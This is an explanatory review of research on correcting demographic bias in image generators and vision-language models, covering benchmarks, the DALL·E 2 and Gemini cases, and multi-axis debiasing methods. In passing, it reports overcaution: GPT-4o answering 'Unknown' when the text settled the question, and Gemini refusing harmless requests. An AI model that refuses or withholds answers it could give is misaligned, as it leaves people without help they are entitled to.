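The highest and lowest skews both moved closer to zero in all four models on all three bias tests. However, the debiasing targeted gender, race and age, so these tests can't show whether it affected a demographic attribute that wasn't targeted.

The main scores also combine the three axes by taking the most extreme skew for each concept. If the skew for old people fell from 0.6 to 0.3 while the skew for men rose from 0.1 to 0.3, the score would improve even though gender bias had grown. Cheng and colleagues do report separate results by race for two models, and these improved for every racial group.

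In another experiment, researchers trained two models on one group of concepts and tested them on the others, for example training on personality and testing on education. Of the 24 scores for concepts outside the training group, 22 improved and two got slightly worse. This is a helpful spillover between topics, though not between demographic axes.

The size of these improvements is hard to interpret. With seven equally common racial groups, the highest possible skew is log 7, or about 1.95, but the paper reports an average skew of 3.98 for one model on education. A skew that high would require groups that make up less than 2% of the images, but Cheng and colleagues describe the dataset as balanced.

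The effect was clearer with their comparison method, POPE. It was designed to stop models from describing things that aren't in the image, and the researchers adapted it to reduce bias. In all four models, it moved the lowest skew closer to zero on questions about occupations but further from zero on the 18 other concepts, a harm that a developer who tested only occupations would have missed. For LLaVA-7B, the lowest skew improved from -2.06 to -0.51 on occupations and worsened from -1.62 to -2.54 on the other concepts.

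### Fairness instructions

A simpler correction is to tell the model to be fair. Chen, Cai and colleagues tested this in *Fairness Failure Modes of Multimodal LLMs*. They used MultiBBQ, which adds generated images to questions from BBQ, the test Paraschou and colleagues used on language models. An image might show a woman and a man, with the question "Who in the image wants to quit STEM?" As in BBQ, the right answer is "Unknown" unless the text gives the answer.

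The benchmark's fairness score is the harmonic mean of accuracy in three situations: an unclear image alone, an unclear image with text, and an image with text that settles the question. This makes the score low if accuracy in any one situation is low. GPT-4o was about 99% accurate in both unclear situations but only 24.5% accurate when the text settled the question, so its overall score was 49.2%. It often answered "Unknown" even when it had enough information to answer.

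Chen and colleagues tried three corrections: an instruction to avoid stereotypes, a request to reason before answering, and both together. The instruction helped most of the open models but lowered the scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. This may be because such a warning helps a model that guesses too readily but makes an overcautious model even more reluctant to answer. Reasoning raised GPT-4o's score from 49.2% to 81.4% and lowered Gemma 3 12B's from 73.5% to 67.3%.

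These corrections have no single targeted axis, so the changes in overall score aren't evidence of spillover. The results before correction do show why each axis needs its own score:

| Model | Fairness score: gender, race, religion, age | Bias score: gender, race, religion, age |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.2, 25.4, 27.4, 75.3 | 5.4, 1.3, 3.4, 12.0 |
| GPT-5 | 87.0, 52.9, 31.8, 86.6 | 4.6, 1.9, 3.2, 6.4 |
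| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.8, 93.7, 84.3, 88.8 | 2.2, 2.8, 9.2, 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 93.8, 92.0, 86.2, 83.8 | 3.5, 4.2, 7.3, 12.1 |

The bias score is based on how often a model wrongly gives the stereotyped answer. GPT-4o had its lowest bias score on race, but also its lowest fairness score. It rarely answered with a racial stereotype, but it often failed to give the correct answer. A test that counted only stereotyped answers would make race look like GPT-4o's best axis.

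Bias was higher on age than on gender in 24 of the 28 models. This could be because developers worked harder to reduce gender bias, or because the age questions are more difficult. Without scores from before safety training, nobody can tell whether the training affected the difference.

Chen and colleagues also replaced the images with blank ones, so that the models had to rely on the text. A model's fairness with blank images strongly predicted its fairness with real images, and most models were less fair with images of people than with blank ones. Much of the bias therefore seems to come from the underlying language model, as Hirota and colleagues had concluded about captioning. If so, the side effects of debiasing a language model could carry over to a vision-language model built on it.

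### Benchmarks that measure more than gender

Before-and-after comparisons are also difficult because images of women and men differ in more than gender. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, examined four widely used collections of real photographs. Using only a list of the objects in each image, a classifier guessed the person's gender correctly 71% to 81% of the time. Accuracy was 58% to 66% using only backgrounds, and close to chance using only lighting in three of the four collections.

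They then made small changes to the photographs that left the person's gender recognisable, and measured gender bias again. For models that answer questions, bias was the gap between how often the model answered "Yes" about men and about women, on questions such as "Is this person selfish?" The effect of a change to the images was

Δ = 100 × |original bias − new bias| / |original bias|

Hiding 10% of the objects changed the bias score of LLaVA-OneVision by 20.1% on average. Slightly blurring the background changed it by 166% on one collection. Changing the lighting usually had little effect. Hiding objects also moved Qwen2-VL from the least biased model to the second most biased.

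The largest percentages can exaggerate the problem. Hirota and colleagues excluded only gaps below 0.5 percentage points, so a rise from 0.6 to 1.6 points counts as an increase of 167%. Some results were erratic. On one collection, hiding 10%, 20% and 30% of the objects changed Qwen2-VL's score by 41%, 2% and 69%. That pattern would be unlikely if the objects had a steady influence, so part of the change may be noise or errors caused by the damaged images.

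Even so, the problem affects any test of a correction. Suppose training reduces a model's gender gap from 5 points to 4, a fall of 20%. Hiding a tenth of the objects could change the gap by as much without any training. Using the same photographs before and after training doesn't solve this, because training may have changed how the model responds to kitchens or sports equipment instead of how it responds to women and men.

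A spillover test has the same weakness for every type of bias it measures. For example, if most older people in an image collection are shown indoors, a gender correction that makes the model less sensitive to indoor scenes could look like a reduction in age bias.

Counterfactual images avoid much of this by keeping the scene nearly constant, but Hirota and colleagues warn that image generators add biases of their own. On MultiBBQ, at least, models' overall fairness scores on generated images correlated at 0.98 with their scores on real photographs. For collections of real photographs, Hirota and colleagues recommend reporting Δ alongside the bias score. In a test of mitigation, that means measuring Δ before and after the correction, on the targeted and untargeted axes.

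## What side effects have appeared in commercial image generators?

Companies have documented two main side effects in their own image generators. A safety filter made the training data for OpenAI's DALL·E 2 less balanced by gender, and diversity tuning led Google's Gemini to produce historically inaccurate images of people. Neither is an example of correcting one social bias and worsening another.

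### A safety filter that removed women

In a 2022 post about DALL·E 2's training data, OpenAI described using classifiers to remove violent and sexual images. It set them to catch nearly all such images, which also produced many false alarms. The classifiers removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed images didn't violate OpenAI's content policy.

To test the filter's effect, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the copy trained on the full data generated more images of men than women, while the copy trained on the filtered data generated images of men almost exclusively. OpenAI's post gives no image counts for this comparison.

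Filtering made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" 6% less frequent. If the two words had been equally common before, "woman" would have gone from 50% of their combined uses to about 48%. That shift is too small to explain why women CEOs nearly disappeared. The filter may have removed more women from business scenes than from other images, or the model may have amplified the change.

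OpenAI suggested two reasons for the imbalance. The original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and the classifiers themselves may have been biased.

This filter was meant to improve safety, not reduce bias, so the result isn't bias spillover as defined here. But it works like the composition effect, because removing images for one reason also changes the proportions of different groups in the data whenever the removal rate differs between those groups.

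OpenAI's remedy was to give some of the remaining images more weight in training. Its example is a dataset of equal numbers of cats and dogs, from which a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance. For real images, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and set

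weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the image's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. OpenAI kept this classifier simple so that it would learn which broad categories had become rarer rather than the filter's exact rule.

With the weights applied, one word was 1% less frequent than in the unfiltered data and the other was 1% more frequent. The post lists the words in a different order here, so it is unclear which became rarer. OpenAI also fine-tuned the filtered model with the weights and found that the model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples the company had checked. The method is meant only to undo the filter's effect, so a model that matched the unfiltered one would still draw more male than female CEOs.

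The *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that OpenAI later made its training-data filters less selective, which enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women.

### Gemini's historical figures

In 2022, OpenAI introduced a technique to diversify the people in DALL·E 2's images when a prompt, such as "firefighter", described a person without giving a race or gender. OpenAI reported that users were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. Because that figure measures only whether users noticed more diversity, we can't tell from it whether the added people differed in age, dress or surroundings.

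Google's similar attempt became the best-known failure of this kind. In February 2024, three weeks after launching image generation in the Gemini app, the company paused its images of people. In *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, Morris (2024) reported that critics including Elon Musk had called Google "woke" over misleading images of historical figures.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), Google explained that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because users anywhere in the world might ask for football players or someone walking a dog. It said the tuning didn't account for requests that clearly shouldn't produce a range, such as those about particular historical groups. The model also became more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

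The images were inaccurate because the tuning overcorrected. The right mix of people depends on the request, so tuning that suits "football players" overshoots for the Founding Fathers of the United States. The error was in race itself, which the tuning was meant to diversify. In its account, Google gives no figures and doesn't mention age, clothing or any other attribute that the tuning didn't target.

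The refusals are a different problem, but they would also be a bias of the kind Google was trying to reduce if Gemini refused requests for some groups more often than for others. Raghavan wrote that Google hadn't wanted Gemini to refuse to generate images of any particular group, but he didn't say how often it had.

### The factuality tax

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a diversity instruction reduces historical accuracy in DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0. The researchers couldn't test Gemini because Google had paused its generation of images of people.

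The benchmark has 756 items, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each item consists of a historical event, a group of participants, and labels for which races or genders took part and which was the most common. GPT-4o generated the events and labelled them using Wikipedia passages. Two people checked 130 of the items and found about 93% of the labels correct.

For each item, the researchers asked for an image showing the participants' faces, with or without a diversity instruction. One instruction was to show people "from diverse racial groups". The other added that anyone could have the role regardless of skin colour. The gender versions were similar. The FairFace classifier then sorted each face into one of seven races or two genders.

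Suppose everyone at an event was White, and an image of it shows White, Black and East Asian people. The image is right about five of the seven races, because it includes White people and leaves out four of the six absent groups. Its accuracy on the groups present is 5/7, or 71%. It wrongly adds two groups, so its excess diversity is 2/7, or 29%.

The table shows results for DALL·E 3. "Irrespective" is the second instruction.

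| Items and prompt | Accuracy on the most common group | Accuracy on the groups present | Excess diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, no instruction | 77.4% | 64.9% | 19.0% |
| Race, "from diverse racial groups" | 72.3% | 56.6% | 28.4% |
| Race, "irrespective" | 72.2% | 56.4% | 31.0% |
| Race, "irrespective" with Wikipedia facts | 81.1% | 69.5% | 14.4% |
| Gender, no instruction | 82.8% | 78.4% | 5.2% |
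| Gender, "irrespective" | 81.3% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Gender, "irrespective" with Wikipedia facts | 85.9% | 79.3% | 0.9% |

The table leaves out the other gender instruction because its published scores for DALL·E 3 are identical to those for Stable Diffusion on every measure, which is probably a copying error.

Both instructions made the images less accurate, but DALL·E 3 was already inaccurate without them. An excess of 19% means the average image showed about 1.3 more racial groups than had taken part. Some of that excess could come from FairFace's mistakes, since one misclassified face can add a group.

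The scores for the most common race also overstate accuracy. An image that gets the most common race wrong still scores 71%, because it gets credit for the five races that aren't the most common in either the image or the historical record. The same mistake with gender scores 0, because there are only two categories.

Wan and colleagues report that the instructions increased excess diversity by 182% on average and reduced accuracy by 11%. The 182% averages two increases in DALL·E 3, 57% for race and 307% for gender. The gender increase is so large mainly because there was little excess gender diversity before the instructions were added. Excess diversity rose by about 11 percentage points for race and 16 for gender.

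The instructions increased racial diversity in 54.7% of the race items, and accuracy fell in 63.8% of those. Accuracy didn't fall in the other items where diversity rose, possibly because the added groups were ones that DALL·E 3 had wrongly left out.

The proposed fix uses a language model to identify who took part in the event before it writes the image prompt. One version relies on what the model learned in training, and the other uses passages from Wikipedia. Simply telling the model to think step by step worked less reliably. In some cases its output correctly stated that only men had taken part but still included a plan to add women.

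DALL·E 3 was more accurate with Wikipedia facts and the "irrespective" instruction than with no instruction. However, this test favours the Wikipedia version because it finds its passages with the same search procedure the researchers used to label the benchmark. The benchmark also covers only historical events, so it can't show whether the fix preserves diversity for an ordinary request such as "a doctor".

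Like the Gemini case, these results concern only the attribute that the instruction targets. Wan and colleagues report race scores for the race items and gender scores for the gender items, so we can't tell from these scores whether asking for racial diversity also changed the share of women.

### The US order on "woke AI"

The controversy over historical images also reached US policy. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), cites the example of an AI model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The practices it objects to include "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs."

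The order's requirements apply to large language models that federal agencies buy. It calls for guidance on what agencies should consider for other kinds of models. It therefore doesn't directly prohibit diversity instructions in a standalone image generator, but it could affect a chatbot that adds such instructions before passing a request to an image generator.

The order's supporters argue that building social agendas into a model makes it less accurate, and that the government has a duty not to buy models that are less truthful as a result. Critics answer that there is no proof that any major chatbot was intentionally designed to give liberal answers (Michigan Public, 2025). Chinasa Okolo of the Brookings Institution told the broadcaster that people often blame the model when its answers don't match their views.

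On the image example, Google had confirmed that its diversity tuning was at fault but said the inaccuracies were unintended.

### What OpenAI publishes

The order allows vendors to meet part of its neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as system prompts and evaluations. OpenAI has published demographic evaluations before. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares the image generator it added to ChatGPT in March 2025 with DALL·E 3. These are the results for prompts that describe one person, such as "a doctor":

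| Share of images | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 14% | 21% |
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |

The newer model came closer than DALL·E 3 to an even split on gender, race and skin tone, although the share of East Asian people fell. For prompts like "the founding fathers", its images matched the expected demographics 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL·E 3. More diversity on open requests didn't come with less accuracy on historical ones, at least on OpenAI's own prompts.

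The card reports gender and race separately, as 21% women and 19% Black people, so Black women could make up anywhere from 0% to 19% of the images. The card has no results for age, clothing or surroundings. It also compares two models that work in different ways, so it can't isolate the effect of any bias correction.

OpenAI's cards for two later models, the *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026), report how often the systems produce or block images that break OpenAI's rules on matters such as sexual content and violence. Neither card gives demographic results for any axis.

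The September card says that OpenAI still uses safety classifiers to filter its training data. Similar filtering made women rarer in the data for DALL·E 2, but the card doesn't say whether OpenAI checked for the same effect, or whether the system blocks images of some groups more often than others.

The cost of generating test images is unlikely to be the obstacle. Comparing two batches to within about 5 percentage points takes roughly 770 images per batch, and OpenAI puts its output at more than 3 billion images a week, according to The Next Web. These gaps are in OpenAI's cards, and other companies may disclose more or less.

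### Independent audits

Outside researchers have measured several axes at once in recent commercial models. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 1,600 images each with Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, using four prompts that specify nothing about the person. About 96% of Gemini's people and 97% of GPT's were classified as White. Gender differed sharply between the models, and so did its relationship with age:

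| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5: women, average age | Gemini: women, average age |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 0.8%, 33.7 | 86.5%, 24.1 |
| "an individual" | 8.0%, 32.9 | 89.8%, 25.3 |
| "a person" | 36.2%, 31.2 | 99.0%, 28.1 |
| "someone" | 72.5%, 29.0 | 99.5%, 28.5 |

In GPT Image 1.5, the average age of the people shown falls as the share of women rises. This could be a composition effect, since the figures are almost exactly what would result if the model drew men at about 34 and women at about 27 whatever the prompt. Balancing gender would then lower the average age, much as in the musician example. The age classifier could also be underestimating women's apparent ages.

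The composition effect can't explain Gemini's results, where the prompts that produced more women also produced older people. Gemini's men would need an average age below zero, so the wording of the prompts must have changed how old the people looked. Because there were only four prompts, the pattern in GPT Image 1.5 could also be partly a coincidence.

Balestri suggests that Gemini's large majority of women may be an overcorrection of an older bias towards men. This is a guess, since the audit had no version of the model without the suspected correction to compare. If Google did correct for gender, the correction did little to reduce racial bias on these prompts, as none of Gemini's 1,600 images showed a person classified as Black.

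In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) examined how attractive generated people look, which developers rarely report. They tested 27 generators, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney v8, with prompts that named a racial, ethnic or national group, a sex and an occupation but never mentioned looks.

Faces generated from prompts for White people scored higher than those for Black people in every generator, on both main automated measures. The average gap on the primary measure was 0.61 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 in photographs of real people, so the scoring model's bias toward White faces is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The size of the gap is less certain because the automated scores agreed only moderately with human ratings.

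Alvero and colleagues didn't test a correction, but many corrections add the kind of demographic words they used in their prompts. A service could therefore balance the races in its images and still make some groups look less attractive than others.

Researchers can also apply their own corrections to commercial models by rewriting the prompts. *KG-FairDiff* (2026) did this with models including GPT-Image-1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and scored race, gender and age. A company's built-in corrections are harder to study because outsiders usually can't switch them off to see what the model draws without them.

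## Can several biases be reduced without worsening others?

A correction can reduce several biases at once if it targets them together. The evidence is best for correcting gender and race bias together, sometimes with age bias as well. Even the most carefully designed methods do little to keep other biases from worsening if they aren't explicitly targeted.

### InterMit

InterMit, which Shukla and colleagues built on top of BiasConnect, predicts the side effects of each possible correction before choosing one. It works like this:

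1. The user picks the axes to correct, sets a target distribution for each, and gives each axis a priority. The priorities add up to 1.
2. InterMit generates images, measures the bias on each chosen axis from 0 to 1, and averages these biases using the priorities as weights.
3. If the average is above a threshold (0.35 in the experiments), InterMit scores every correction it could make. The score is the correction's predicted effect on each chosen axis, its Intersectional Sensitivity, averaged with the same weights.
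4. InterMit applies the correction with the highest score, generates new images and measures the biases again.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the average falls below the threshold.

Suppose a developer wants to correct gender, age and clothing in images of musicians, and gives gender a priority of 0.5 and the other two 0.25 each. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| | Gender | Age | Clothing | Weighted average |
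|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias at the start | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Predicted effect of correcting gender | +0.80 | -0.30 | +0.30 | +0.40 |
| Predicted effect of correcting age | +0.10 | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.15 |
| Predicted effect of correcting clothing | -0.10 | 0.00 | +0.60 | +0.10 |

The score for correcting gender bias is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.25 × (−0.30) + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.40, the highest of the three, so InterMit corrects gender bias. If the predictions are right, gender bias falls to 0 and clothing bias to 0.30, while age bias rises to 0.70. The weighted average would then be 0.25, which is below the threshold, so InterMit would stop.

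The musicians' ages are much more skewed than before, but the average fell because the other two biases shrank. Changing the priorities can leave a different bias uncorrected. With priorities of 0.5 for age and 0.25 for each of the others, InterMit would correct age and stop at an average of 0.325, leaving gender bias at 0.70. Shukla and colleagues note that InterMit can warn the user when a correction harms another axis. A stricter version could keep running while any chosen axis is worse than at the start.

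InterMit doesn't account for predicted harm to axes that the user didn't choose. If a developer listed only ethnicity for athletes, InterMit would diversify their ethnicity even though BiasConnect predicts that this would make more of them men. InterMit may still correct an unchosen axis if that is expected to help the chosen ones. For journalists in Stable Diffusion 3.5, the user prioritised clothing and emotion, and InterMit corrected only ethnicity, which brought the average down to 0.26.

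At its best, the method needs fewer corrections than there are biases. For images of nurses from Stable Diffusion 3.5, with equal priority on body type, surroundings and clothing, the average bias fell from 0.98 to 0.50 after the first correction and to 0.19 after the second. Clothing needed no correction of its own, because varying the surroundings also varied the clothes.

### How InterMit compares with ITI-GEN

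Shukla and colleagues compared InterMit with ITI-GEN on Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each of 26 occupations, they picked two to five bias axes at random and gave them equal priority. InterMit corrected for bias by rewriting prompts.

| | ITI-GEN | InterMit |
|---|---|---|
| Average remaining bias | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Axes corrected per occupation | 3.15 | 2.38 |
| Image quality, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

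ITI-GEN is limited to three axes, and nine of the occupations had four or five, so the researchers overrode the limit. That put ITI-GEN at a disadvantage but doesn't explain the whole gap between it and InterMit. Police officers had only three axes, and ITI-GEN still left a bias of 0.58, compared with 0.39 for InterMit. ITI-GEN did better than InterMit for social workers, leaving a bias of 0.18 compared with 0.24.

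InterMit needed fewer corrections partly because it can stop early, whereas ITI-GEN always corrects every axis. For philosophers, the chosen axes were clothing and disability, and InterMit corrected only clothing before stopping at an average bias of 0.33 across the two. Even if clothing were perfectly balanced, the disability bias would still have been 0.66. Stopping early can't explain why InterMit left less bias, though, since further corrections would normally reduce it.

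In other cases, InterMit ran out of useful corrections before it reached the threshold. For chefs, the average bias was still 0.69 after InterMit corrected both chosen axes, emotion and disability.

The comparison also doesn't separate two differences between the methods. InterMit chooses its corrections by their predicted effects, and it rewrites prompts, whereas ITI-GEN adds learned tokens. The researchers could have isolated the benefit of choosing corrections by predicted effect by also rewriting prompts for the same axes in a random order. Without that test, prompt rewriting could still explain much of InterMit's advantage, and an independent replication of ITI-GEN makes this more likely.

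### Why each extra axis makes the task harder

ITI-GEN learns its tokens from a separate set of reference images for each attribute. The original paper, *ITI-GEN* (2023), reported that these tokens could be combined to produce diverse images across any combination of attributes. *Reproducibility Study of "ITI-GEN"* (Gallo Fernández, Matișan et al., 2024) confirmed most of the paper's claims but not this one.

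They generated headshots for every combination of two, three and four yes-or-no attributes, and used KL divergence to measure how far the results were from an even split. The KL divergence is 0 when every combination is equally common.

| Attributes | ITI-GEN | Plain prompts | Prompts with negative prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, age | 0.051 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Gender, age, eyeglasses | 0.379 | 0.125 | 0.0005 |
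| Gender, age, eyeglasses, smiling | 0.356 | 0.033 | 0.0003 |

Plain prompts simply state the attributes, but they handle absence badly. Asking for a person "without glasses" makes glasses more likely. A negative prompt solves this by listing what the image should not contain. At each step, the model combines two predictions of the noise:

prediction = U + 7.5 × (P − U)

Here P is the prediction for the wanted prompt and U is the prediction for the unwanted one, such as "eyeglasses". The formula pushes the image towards the wanted prompt and away from the unwanted one.

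The figures for ITI-GEN may exaggerate its failures, because CLIP labelled the images. On moustaches alone, ITI-GEN scored 0.281 with CLIP's labels and 0 when the researchers labelled the images by hand. But the researchers also saw that with four attributes, ITI-GEN's young and old people looked almost the same age.

In their replication, Gallo Fernández and colleagues also traced one of ITI-GEN's side effects to its reference images. ITI-GEN couldn't produce bald women, and most of the bald people in its reference images were men. To test whether this was the cause, they changed the reference images for eyeglasses so that everyone with glasses was a man and everyone without them was a woman. When they then asked for women with glasses, ITI-GEN produced men. When all the reference images showed men, with and without glasses, it learned the attribute correctly. Skewed reference images can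 therefore entangle two attributes even when the generator can separate them.

Prompt rewriting handles attributes that are hard to put into words, such as a precise skin tone, less well than ITI-GEN does. With both approaches, the number of combinations multiplies with each added attribute. Eight axes with three values each give 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations, and a ninth would triple that. ITI-GEN's training goes through every combination, so its training time grows exponentially with the number of attributes. To correct ethnicity, age, disability, gender and body type for doctors in Stable Diffusion 3.5, InterMit needed 6 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 432 different prompts.

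Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, give a more extreme case, in which 27 attributes define more than 7 billion groups. No test could generate enough images to measure them all. Their alternative is to look for the single worst gap within a limited family of groups:

MPR = max |average of c over generated images − average of c over reference images|

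MPR stands for multi-group proportional representation, and c is a rule that sorts images, such as "shows a woman" or "shows an old Black man". Rules that use three attributes catch skewed combinations that single-attribute rules miss, but they need more images. The developer has to decide how fine a skew is worth detecting.

### Training on gender and race together

Shen and colleagues provide the clearest comparison between correcting one bias and correcting two. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to balance gender, race, or both, and tested each version on 50 occupations absent from the training prompts. The bias score is the average difference between the shares of any two groups. The last column uses the eight combinations of two genders and four races.

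| Trained to balance | Gender | Race | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Gender and race | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

Each single-axis correction made the other axis slightly worse. Those increases are small compared with the differences between occupations, so they are only weak evidence of harm. The benefit of joint training is much clearer, because it reduced each bias by more than training on that axis alone did. The score of 0.06 for combinations is also close to the best the test could show. With 160 images per occupation, even a perfectly balanced model would score about 0.03 by chance.

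Targeting gender and race bias together doesn't guarantee that both will fall. Shen and colleagues also applied debiasVL, which removes biased directions from the text embedding, to gender and race together. It raised the gender score from 0.67 to 0.99 and the race score from 0.42 to 0.47. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) lowered the race score to 0.36 but raised the gender score to 0.72.

The successful joint correction also lowered the share of people classified as old (about 39 or over) from 20.2% to 14.7%, although it did not target age. This drop is too large to be sampling noise, but it could come from either the new mix of people or a change in how the model draws them.

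Shen and colleagues then added a target of 25% old people. The share rose to 24.8%, and the scores for gender and race hardly changed. The researchers trained the model to match the age target within each combination of gender and race, so that it couldn't meet the target by showing White women as young and Black men as old. However, a developer has to notice the age problem before setting a target for it.

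Jung and colleagues fine-tuned a model to reduce MPR directly. At first, they trained only on the worst current gap, and the model could improve on gender but lose that progress when training switched to race. They solved this by storing recent images and the rules that had exposed the worst gaps, so that training kept penalising earlier gaps along with the current one.

They compared the result with four other methods on occupations such as chef, nurse and taxi driver. Lower scores are better:

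| Method | Axes it targeted | Gap on gender | Gap on gender, age and race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | None | 1.18 | 1.89 |
| Entigen | Gender | 1.05 | 1.61 |
| UCE | Gender | 0.80 | 1.56 |
| FairDiffusion | Gender | 0.27 | 1.32 |
| ITI-GEN | Gender, age, race | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Fine-tuning on MPR | Gender, age, race | 0.08 | 0.25 |

The methods that targeted only gender left large gaps when the measure also included age and race. Their combined scores still improved on average, so the table shows biases these methods neglected more than biases they introduced. For CEOs, however, UCE's images were further from the reference than the uncorrected model's when the measure included race.

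ITI-GEN did well here with three axes, the most it was designed for, although its images matched the prompts slightly less closely than the other methods' images did. This supports the view that Shukla and colleagues' comparison understated what ITI-GEN can do within its limits.

Developers may not always need to train on the axes together. *LightFair* (2025) trained one small add-on for gender and another for race, then loaded both into Stable Diffusion 1.5. Across six combinations of gender and race, the bias score fell from 0.29 to 0.14.

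### Editing combined attributes with MIST

MIST (Yesiltepe et al., 2024) edits the model's cross-attention weights using the prompt's end vector, which summarises the whole prompt.

To correct images of lawyers, MIST takes the end vector s from "a lawyer" and the end vector g from a prompt such as "a female lawyer". It then looks for new weights W that minimise

‖W(g − s)‖² + λ‖W − W₀‖²

where W₀ is the original matrix. The first term brings the contributions of the two prompts closer together, and the second keeps the edit small. For combined attributes, MIST puts the differences for several groups, such as young women and old men, into the first term and handles them in one edit. The editing continues until CLIP finds an even mix in a batch of 200 images.

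On gender alone, MIST reduced the average bias score across a standard list of occupations from 0.67 to 0.13, where 0 is an even split and 1 means everyone has the same gender. UCE reduced it to 0.22. The score fell more on a smaller set of nine occupations, from 0.86 to 0.14, but those occupations were more skewed to begin with.

Yesiltepe and colleagues tested MIST on combined attributes, including gender with race, age or eyeglasses. They generated 500 images per test and report a uniform mix in most cases. They used CLIP to label the images, but caution that its labels for race are unreliable. MIST also used CLIP to determine when to stop editing, so the test partly measures whether MIST satisfied the same classifier that guided it.

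The MIST paper tested for side effects on other occupations rather than on other axes of bias. After each edit, it compared images of unedited occupations with the original model's images, pixel by pixel. MIST changed the images of most of these occupations less than the competing methods did, so correcting images of lawyers is unlikely to change images of nurses much. The test can't show whether correcting the lawyers' gender also changes their clothes or surroundings.

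### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Several newer methods also address gender and racial bias together. Park and colleagues trained a joint version of Entanglement-Free Attention, which tries to confine changes to the person. Sambandham and Schön tested their joint steering of text embeddings on four more professions in FLUX, and racial diversity improved in all four. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) adjusts images during generation and produces a wider range of gender and race combinations for strongly skewed professions, but it shows this with example images instead of counts.

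*Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, by Korada, Lolla and Biswas, describes SelfDebias, a method designed to work without a list of axes such as gender or race. It generates 2,000 images for a prompt, clusters them by similarity, as measured by CLIP, and splits those clusters into smaller ones. When generating new images, it adjusts the network's internal activations to spread each batch more evenly over the clusters.

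In images of faces, all three demographic biases fell at once. The gender score fell from 0.317 to 0.015, the race score from 0.387 to 0.237, and the age score from 0.488 to 0.272. The score for combinations of the three fell less, from 0.385 to 0.297. Image quality worsened, with FID, the distance from a collection of reference images, rising from 72.4 to 87.1. When the method balanced only two clusters, which matched gender, FID fell slightly.

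The clusters don't correspond neatly to social groups. In one example, the first cluster contained mostly men and another contained people with darker skin, while two others were mixed. SelfDebias can therefore reduce a bias that nobody listed, but only if that bias separates the clusters. It also can't add groups that the original model never generates.

### Which distribution should be the target?

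All of these methods need a target, and the same change can be an improvement against one target and a harm against another. When Shukla and colleagues balanced the clothing in Kandinsky's images of computer programmers, the change scored +0.88 against an even split but -0.79 against their 48 real photographs. These scores would result if 45 of 48 generated programmers and 44 of the 48 real ones wore informal clothes, so the generated images probably matched the photographs closely before any correction. The scores for Stable Diffusion 3.5 also turned negative when measured against the photographs.

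Equal shares are the usual choice. The ITI-GEN and MIST papers use them, as do Shen and colleagues in their main experiments. Shen and colleagues argue that biased images can spread a skewed view of the world and restrict opportunities for minority groups, and that images have a lasting influence on how people think and act. On this view, copying today's employment figures would help preserve the inequalities behind them.

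However, an even split makes little sense for some attributes. SelfDebias pushes images toward an even split across whatever clusters it finds, including ones with no social meaning. For the prompt "a peaceful moment", it reduced the number of scenes without people from 20 to 16 out of 32. Korada and colleagues present this as debiasing, but it is hard to say why half the images of a peaceful moment should include people.

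Real-world shares suit prompts about particular events. Jung and colleagues argue that a measure shouldn't penalise a model for showing only men when the prompt asks for an athlete at the 2022 men's football World Cup. They also tested the prompt "A photo of a computer programmer for the ENIAC", an early electronic computer whose six original programmers were women. The table shows the gap from each target, where 0 is a perfect match:

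| | Even split | Google Images results |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| FairDiffusion | 0.03 | 0.32 |

FairDiffusion almost eliminates the bias if the target is an even split, but still produces too many men if the target is the historical record. That record is hard to obtain. Jung and colleagues say that accurate images should show only women, but their reference, the top 100 Google Images results, shows mostly women. Shukla and colleagues' photographs of programmers also came from Google Images. Both targets reflect what a search engine displays, which may differ from who did or does the work.

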